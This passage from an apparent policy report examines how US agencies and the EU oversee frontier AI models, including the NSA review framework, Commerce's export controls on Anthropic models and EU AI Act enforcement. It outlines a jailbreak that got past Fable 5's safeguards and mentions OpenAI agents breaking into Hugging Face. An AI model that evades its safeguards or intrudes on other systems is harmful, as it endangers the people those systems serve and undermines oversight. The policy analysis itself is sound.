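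The memorandum also supports the executive order by directing the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI technology, which could include joint testing and research. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes the aim as guarding frontier models against foreign adversaries. Section 3 of the order gives the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence no part in judging the models they help protect.

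The two documents give the NSA several interests in the same model. The agency's director decides whether the model is covered, and its staff help the developer protect the model and are among those meant to use it. Since designation leads to early government access, the NSA could have a reason to set the threshold low. The framework's rules on how officials may use a model under review might prevent this, but the government has not published them.

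### A framework that only companies have seen

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many observers expected to read the framework. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with those three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

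Outsiders know about the framework through people familiar with that briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. Developers of closed-source models keep the weights, the numbers that make the model work, to themselves. One source told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "risk to national security" had a clear definition. Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible, and a mix of administration officials will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access.

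If these accounts are accurate, the framework may be broader than the order because "national-security risk" could include more than cyber skills. But it also appears narrower in that it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Some people think the exclusion will help American open-weight developers by sparing them a review, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

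The government was already reviewing models informally while officials wrote the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, then released the model broadly about two weeks later.

The clearest sign since August that the designation process is in use concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model before release, and he called the review productive. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability, a category the company defines itself. Altman did not say in his published remarks whether the NSA director had designated Astra a covered frontier model.

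Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI because it tests many of the same developers' models.

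### Should the NSA mark its own work?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for errors. One reply is that few organisations know as much as the NSA about breaking into networks. Dividing the work would also take up part of a 30-day window.

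Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors, to keep the expertise while adding a check. These centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government. Her candidates include centres at MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for the government.

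These centres would be more independent of developers than of the Pentagon, which sponsors several of them. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon. Earlier this year the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Anthropic sued. The NSA kept working with the company, which suggests that it has some independence. Even so, a decision about an Anthropic model would be more credible if someone outside the Pentagon had checked it.

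Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. De Mooy (2026) wrote in August, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, that roughly 100 organisations had approved access, with no published rules for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. Publishing the criteria would not reveal how the NSA tests a model, so the security argument for keeping them private seems weak.

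### Dangers the cyber test misses

A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was only average at hacking would fall below the order's threshold. A model that escaped its developer's control without skilled hacking might also fall below it. Hickok adds that the order leaves out privacy and civil liberties. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety (such as keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values) to protecting AI and other systems from attack.

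The order's focus on cyber skills is defensible because officials wrote it in response to a particular danger, and these skills are easier to test than most. CAISI's taskforce covers biology and chemistry separately. The White House accord of 29 September also covers more areas than the order. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists biosecurity, chemical threats and models gaining unintended access to other systems among the areas that signatories must monitor.

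But under the accord, the companies do the monitoring. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by a committee of each company's board by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not give a health department a say in whether a model is too dangerous to release.

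The review also begins too late to prevent incidents that occur while companies are using a new model internally, because it starts when the model is nearly ready for launch. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved.

### How voluntary is it?

Critics of the order's voluntary design make almost opposite complaints. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Others think developers cannot really decline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to events in June, when OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. Altman called the limited launch "bad news".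 The Center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary system of preapproval.

Supporters can point to the clause against licensing and to the industry's reaction. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large developers, welcomed the voluntary approach. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

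Both complaints may be right, but about different companies. A large American developer that sells to the government and depends on its goodwill has little freedom to refuse. Moonshot, which is Chinese and publishes its weights, has no reason to volunteer and apparently no way to do so. So the system is probably closest to compulsory for the companies that were already cooperating.

### What has to stay secret

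Hickok accepts one argument for classification, that adversaries who knew the tests could work out which attack methods the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Smaller developers and researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

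De Mooy suggests that the government publish the standard of evidence and the categories of capability that lead to designation, but leave the tests classified. Export controls have used a similar division for decades. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance that triggered a control, but kept its assessment methods secret. Developers could still build models that fall just below the threshold, but publishing categories reveals much less than publishing a passing score.

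Her other proposals concern procedure and would reveal almost nothing about the tests. When the review period ended, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. A developer could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long each review took and what they decided. The case for withholding the framework itself is even weaker, since officials left it unclassified and have already gone through it with several competing companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, called the decision to withhold it "baffling" on X (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

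Secrecy leaves practical problems unresolved. The Congressional Research Service notes that sensitive details about models could attract attackers once they are gathered in federal systems. It also finds the order unclear about which organisations should do the technical benchmarking and with what resources, because the order relies on money that Congress has already appropriated. It says Congress could consider whether some models should face mandatory tests before release, and how the government's suspension of an Anthropic model will affect other companies' willingness to comply.

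## Which agency can stop a release

A threshold can keep a dangerous model off the market only if some agency can enforce it. No US law lets an agency block a model simply because it is too dangerous. Executive Order 14409 did not change this, because developers take part in its review voluntarily.

When officials wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, they used export-control law, which Congress passed to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. That choice gave the decision to the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the order, although officials feared a cyberattack, which is the NSA's field.

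### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 is especially good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic intended it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was for the public and used the same underlying technology, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. A way around such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

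By Friday 12 June, officials had heard that someone had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's release. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies testing the release also got past the safeguards. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

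*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls that Friday between administration officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Executive Brief's online digest of press reports, *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, lists Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick among the officials. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

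Anthropic said it received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 that evening. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

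Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The permission covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Customers did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that, as conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose any malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also added safeguards against the jailbreak.

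The commitment on future models may have the most lasting effect, because it gives Commerce a role in Anthropic's later releases that no statute gives it. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Under the executive order that Trump had signed four weeks earlier, the order's own review could not be used to require such approval.

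### The evidence behind the order

Most of the public evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute. David Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and officials imposed the controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

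The order may have had a second reason. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays a Semafor report, based on one source, that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access. This would fit the order's legal grounds better than a jailbreak alone. But Forecast International found the report curious, because the government would plausibly have told Anthropic about the suspicion, and Anthropic did not mention it.

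Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, though several of its main points rest on the company's word alone. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It understood the jailbreak as mainly asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

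Outside evidence supports parts of this. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms that he did not explain which military or intelligence uses the models made possible. UK AISI had already found that GPT-5.5 could take over the same simulated company network as Mythos Preview, so models with strong hacking skills were available before Fable 5. That finding does not show how serious this jailbreak was. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, though some presumably wanted the models for their own work.

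The two sides also seem to have been using different baselines. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak added to the abilities attackers could already get elsewhere, and found that it added almost nothing. Sacks and the officials were concerned with what a user could do with the model once its safeguards failed. More testing of Fable 5 might not have settled that disagreement. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, since no safeguard in the industry is perfect. Reddie also thinks that no one can currently build a jailbreak-proof model. A government could reasonably answer that one jailbreak, found within days of launch, suggests that others will follow.

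An interagency review might have produced a shared estimate. Baran mentions that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns, which would mean that at least one agency with the right skills looked at the problem. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Several senior officials took part in the calls, but without a review, none of their agencies had to put a view in writing.

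### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

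The letter cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation against military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review finds the second an odd choice for an order that covered foreign nationals from all countries, including allies.

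A more basic difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 don't receive the model. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets back an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

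Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to a copy of it. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unpersuasive. Engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

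Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. But the letter controlled the models, not particular answers. He considers the legal basis plausible on its face, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if members had thought existing law clearly covered remote access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

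Even if the order was lawful, it did not match the danger. It barred only foreigners from the models, but an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign criminal could. The shutdown was complete only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, including any the company needed to repair the safeguards.

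Export officials also weigh different trade-offs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published an analysis of the dispute, *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic's Latest Models*, by Koren, Kurland and Mehta, and a column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at Commerce. Reinsch argues that controls that are too loose give adversaries military capabilities, while controls that are too tight cut US companies' revenue and encourage foreign buyers to develop alternatives. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He doubts that any technical fix for the models will be permanent. His reasoning is sensible for deciding what China may buy, but it helps little in deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough for the American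 public.

### The request to OpenAI

The government used a lighter method with OpenAI. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request, but press accounts mention no statute or order behind it. Such requests are quick and easy to adjust, and the developer remains formally free to refuse. But when OpenAI received this one, Anthropic's newest models were under export controls, after Anthropic had reportedly refused a request from the government. A company in that position may comply with a demand that a court would reject, and neither the company nor its customers would have a decision to challenge.

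### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about purchasing. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that the company refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use", and the talks broke down.

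On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. The determination did not stop Anthropic from selling its models to anyone else.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August, a California court ruled on his use of the first law, which defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms did not meet that definition. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*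 (2026).

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under this law. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that contractors must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had passed the law to guard against dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

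On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The label under the second law stays in force, despite the company's victory in California.

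Other parts of the government continued to use Anthropic's models. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for trusted partners, including government agencies, more than three months after Hegseth had found that Claude endangered national security. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), had reported in June that parts of the NSA, a Pentagon agency, lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute.

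The two departments also objected to opposite faults. The Pentagon considered Claude's built-in limits too firm because they could stop a defence system from working as expected. Commerce acted because the limits on Fable 5 were too easy to get around. A developer could in principle satisfy both with a model that obeys soldiers but enforces its limits on the public. However, no coordinating body worked out a common position before the departments acted.

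| Measure | Who acted | Power used | What it stopped | Reasons given | Way to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | Export-control law | Both models, in practice for all customers | Legal provisions, without details of the danger | Licence application; lawsuit |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | None reported | Broad launch, for about two weeks | None published | No formal decision to challenge |
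| Supply-chain label | Defense Secretary | Two procurement laws | Use by the Pentagon and in its contractors' defence work | Formal written determination | Lawsuits in two courts |

### Speed, reasons and equal treatment

There is a good argument for acting as fast as Lutnick did. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the view that if foreigners might unlock a model's hacking skills, it is more cautious to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. If a hostile group had got in, each day of delay would have mattered. Anthropic could switch the models back on whenever the government agreed, but nobody can undo an attack. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately cutting off its allies.

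CEPA, a research institute on transatlantic affairs, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. R Street, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for choosing a voluntary system and then, ten days later, using the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

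Urgency may explain why officials did not set out their evidence in the letter they sent on the evening of Friday 12 June, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they did not do so in the following weeks. They could have given Anthropic a confidential written account a few days later and left the order in force meanwhile. Because Hegseth made written findings in the supply-chain case, judges could compare them with the two laws, though they reached different answers. The Washington court also rejected Anthropic's complaint of unfair procedure, partly because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its rationale and let it respond. Anthropic maintains that Congress required a chance to respond before the decision.

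An appeal to the courts would have come too late for Fable 5. Nearly seven months passed between Hegseth's determination and the ruling in Washington, while the export controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's other formal option was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the requirement. It negotiated instead and accepted conditions on its future models. When a block on a release is short, the developer therefore needs a quick appeal to officials who did not impose it. Otherwise it has to bargain with the agency that is blocking the release.

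The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. These facts make it reasonable to suspect hostility towards the company. But officials explain the difference another way, saying that both developers got a request and only OpenAI agreed to it.

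Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because on 12 June the agencies were still writing the classified cyber threshold and had no common standard to compare the two cases against. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders two days before Lutnick's letter arrived. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to write the standards and the procedure if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off.

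## How the European Union divides the work by law

The European Union already has the kind of statute that Anthropic and Rozenshtein want from Congress. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, names the authority that can take a model off the market, the steps it must follow and the court that reviews its decisions. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a "hybrid enforcement model" in which the member states enforce part of the Act and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rest.

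### Models in Brussels, systems in the capitals

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model needs other parts, such as a user interface, before a customer can use it, and the finished product is an AI system. For example, a hiring tool built on the model GPT-5.5 is a system.

Only the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and it must assign this work to its AI Office. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, national authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need help with their own tasks.

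National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, supervise most AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Commission must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board has no veto. The Irish presidency of the EU Council chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board then endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term. Council presidencies last only six months, so the new chair should have more time to learn the job.

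A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. The Commission may act on the alert but does not have to.

Security services have no formal role in this arrangement, because the Act leaves national security to the member states. The AI Office therefore has no equivalent of the NSA to write its cyber tests, and probably relies on national agencies to volunteer intelligence about attackers.

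### From a training plan to a fine

If a developer spread a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over 100 days, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP after 20 days. The Act would then presume that the model had "high-impact capabilities" and classify it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

The Commission should hear about this model well before day 20. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Developers reserve computing power far in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so that deadline could pass before training begins.

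The developer can use the notification to argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must concern the model's capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

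The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, the data and computation used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

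Measuring a model's reach as well as its capability is useful. The panel can also help catch missed models by issuing an alert when a model seems to belong in the category or poses a concrete risk at EU level.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The US government does not have to publish a list of covered frontier models.

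Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its developer must test it (including by simulating attacks), reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

If the AI Office doubts that a developer is complying, the Commission can ask for documents. It can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code.

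The Commission can then request that the developer correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

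The Commission has as much control over this process as the NSA director has over the American one. It can change the compute threshold, choose which models to designate, and fine their developers. But it works from published criteria, the developer has a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before Lutnick's letter arrived in June.

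### Risk tiers that developers write themselves

The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, leaves most of that decision to developers. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed.

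Under the Code's safety chapter, each developer writes a framework that divides every systemic risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer also explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and with what safeguards and margin for error. It must then follow its own criteria and may not release a model whose risk is unacceptable under them. Every framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

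A hypothetical framework for cyberattack risk might place a model in the first tier if it can find known software flaws, the second if it can take over a small undefended network, and the third if it can take over a defended one. One company might sell a second-tier model to anyone, while another might sell one only to vetted customers. Both could satisfy the Code if they justified their choices, although the public would face different risks from two equally capable models.

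This gives companies the first say on a question that Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to answer. The practical case for it is that developers know their models best, and in 2025 the AI Office had little experience to draw on in writing common tiers. The AI Office can still judge whether a framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it. It can also press for changes in private talks before the Commission uses its formal powers.

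The AI Office also influences how companies interpret the Code. In July 2026 it met with the signatories to discuss the clauses that let them judge a model by its marginal risk. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will let companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Strict enforcement would leave developers less room to meet a threshold by choosing a favorable baseline.

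The Code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles that developers must assign: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the management works. It includes a checklist for assigning them. Assigning these roles should make it easier for the AI Office to find out who approved a release, but it does not show whether the approval was wise.

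Much still depends on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results. Without it, the AI Office might not notice if a developer understated its training computation or ran a weak test.

### What changed in 2026

The duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. This delay mattered when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview during that year. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. UK AISI, which has no statute of its own, had already tested the model.

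OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber that month. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, could not yet say who would receive it, but he mentioned the AI Office, the Commission department that contains it, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act made the AI Office responsible for supervising models but apparently did not specify who would handle an urgent cyber question.

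The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and uses formal powers when those fail. It issued its first formal requests for information within weeks, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's date is probably the better one because his firm represents developers in these matters.

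Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to companies including some of the most advanced developers and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

Mondaq calls the August letters legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Act's provisions on models do not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and they allow fines for failing to comply with a request. A developer that ignored the August letters would therefore have risked a fine, despite their title.

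The Commission also took a harder public tone. On 11 September, after several incidents involving AI agents, Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, but the only known steps against model developers were still requests for information.

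The other change was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act and took effect on 27 July. It postponed most rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also changed how work is divided between the Commission and national authorities.

Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same company developed both the system and its model. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same group. A developer therefore cannot change its supervisor by putting a product in a subsidiary. The AI Office also gained exclusive power over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

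The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the AI systems that national authorities supervise even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now inspect company premises, copy records and recover the cost of dealing with breaches. It must notify a country's national authority before banning or restricting a system there, but does not need the authority's consent.

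The Commission's stated reason for centralising supervision was to reduce fragmentation for developers. Another practical problem was the delay in setting up national governance, noted in a recital of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Central supervision helps if a national authority has no staff, but it gives the AI Office more work.

### One hiring tool, several authorities

The law sets a clear boundary, but that boundary can split responsibility for a single product. Suppose, for example, that a tool for ranking job applicants seems to place women lower than equally qualified men. Which authority supervises the tool depends on who made it as well as on what it does.

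| What the authority examines | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The general-purpose model inside the tool | AI Office |
| A hiring tool made by the model's developer | AI Office |
| A hiring tool made by an unrelated company | National market surveillance authority |
| An unrelated employer's use of either tool | National market surveillance authority |
| An EU institution's use of either tool | European Data Protection Supervisor |

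Ireland has divided AI supervision among existing bodies instead of creating a single regulator. By September 2025 it had designated 15 authorities, including the Central Bank, the medicines regulator, the media regulator, the Data Protection Commission and the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. The government also planned a central office to coordinate them.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the workplace body would probably examine the hiring tool. The Data Protection Commission could separately investigate the use of applicants' personal data under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. If the bias came from the model, only the AI Office could act against the model's developer under the AI Act.

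The Irish authority might need information about the model to tell where the fault lay. If it had tried and failed to get that information, it could ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority would not gain the right to test the model itself. The tool's maker can also complain to the Commission about the model's developer.

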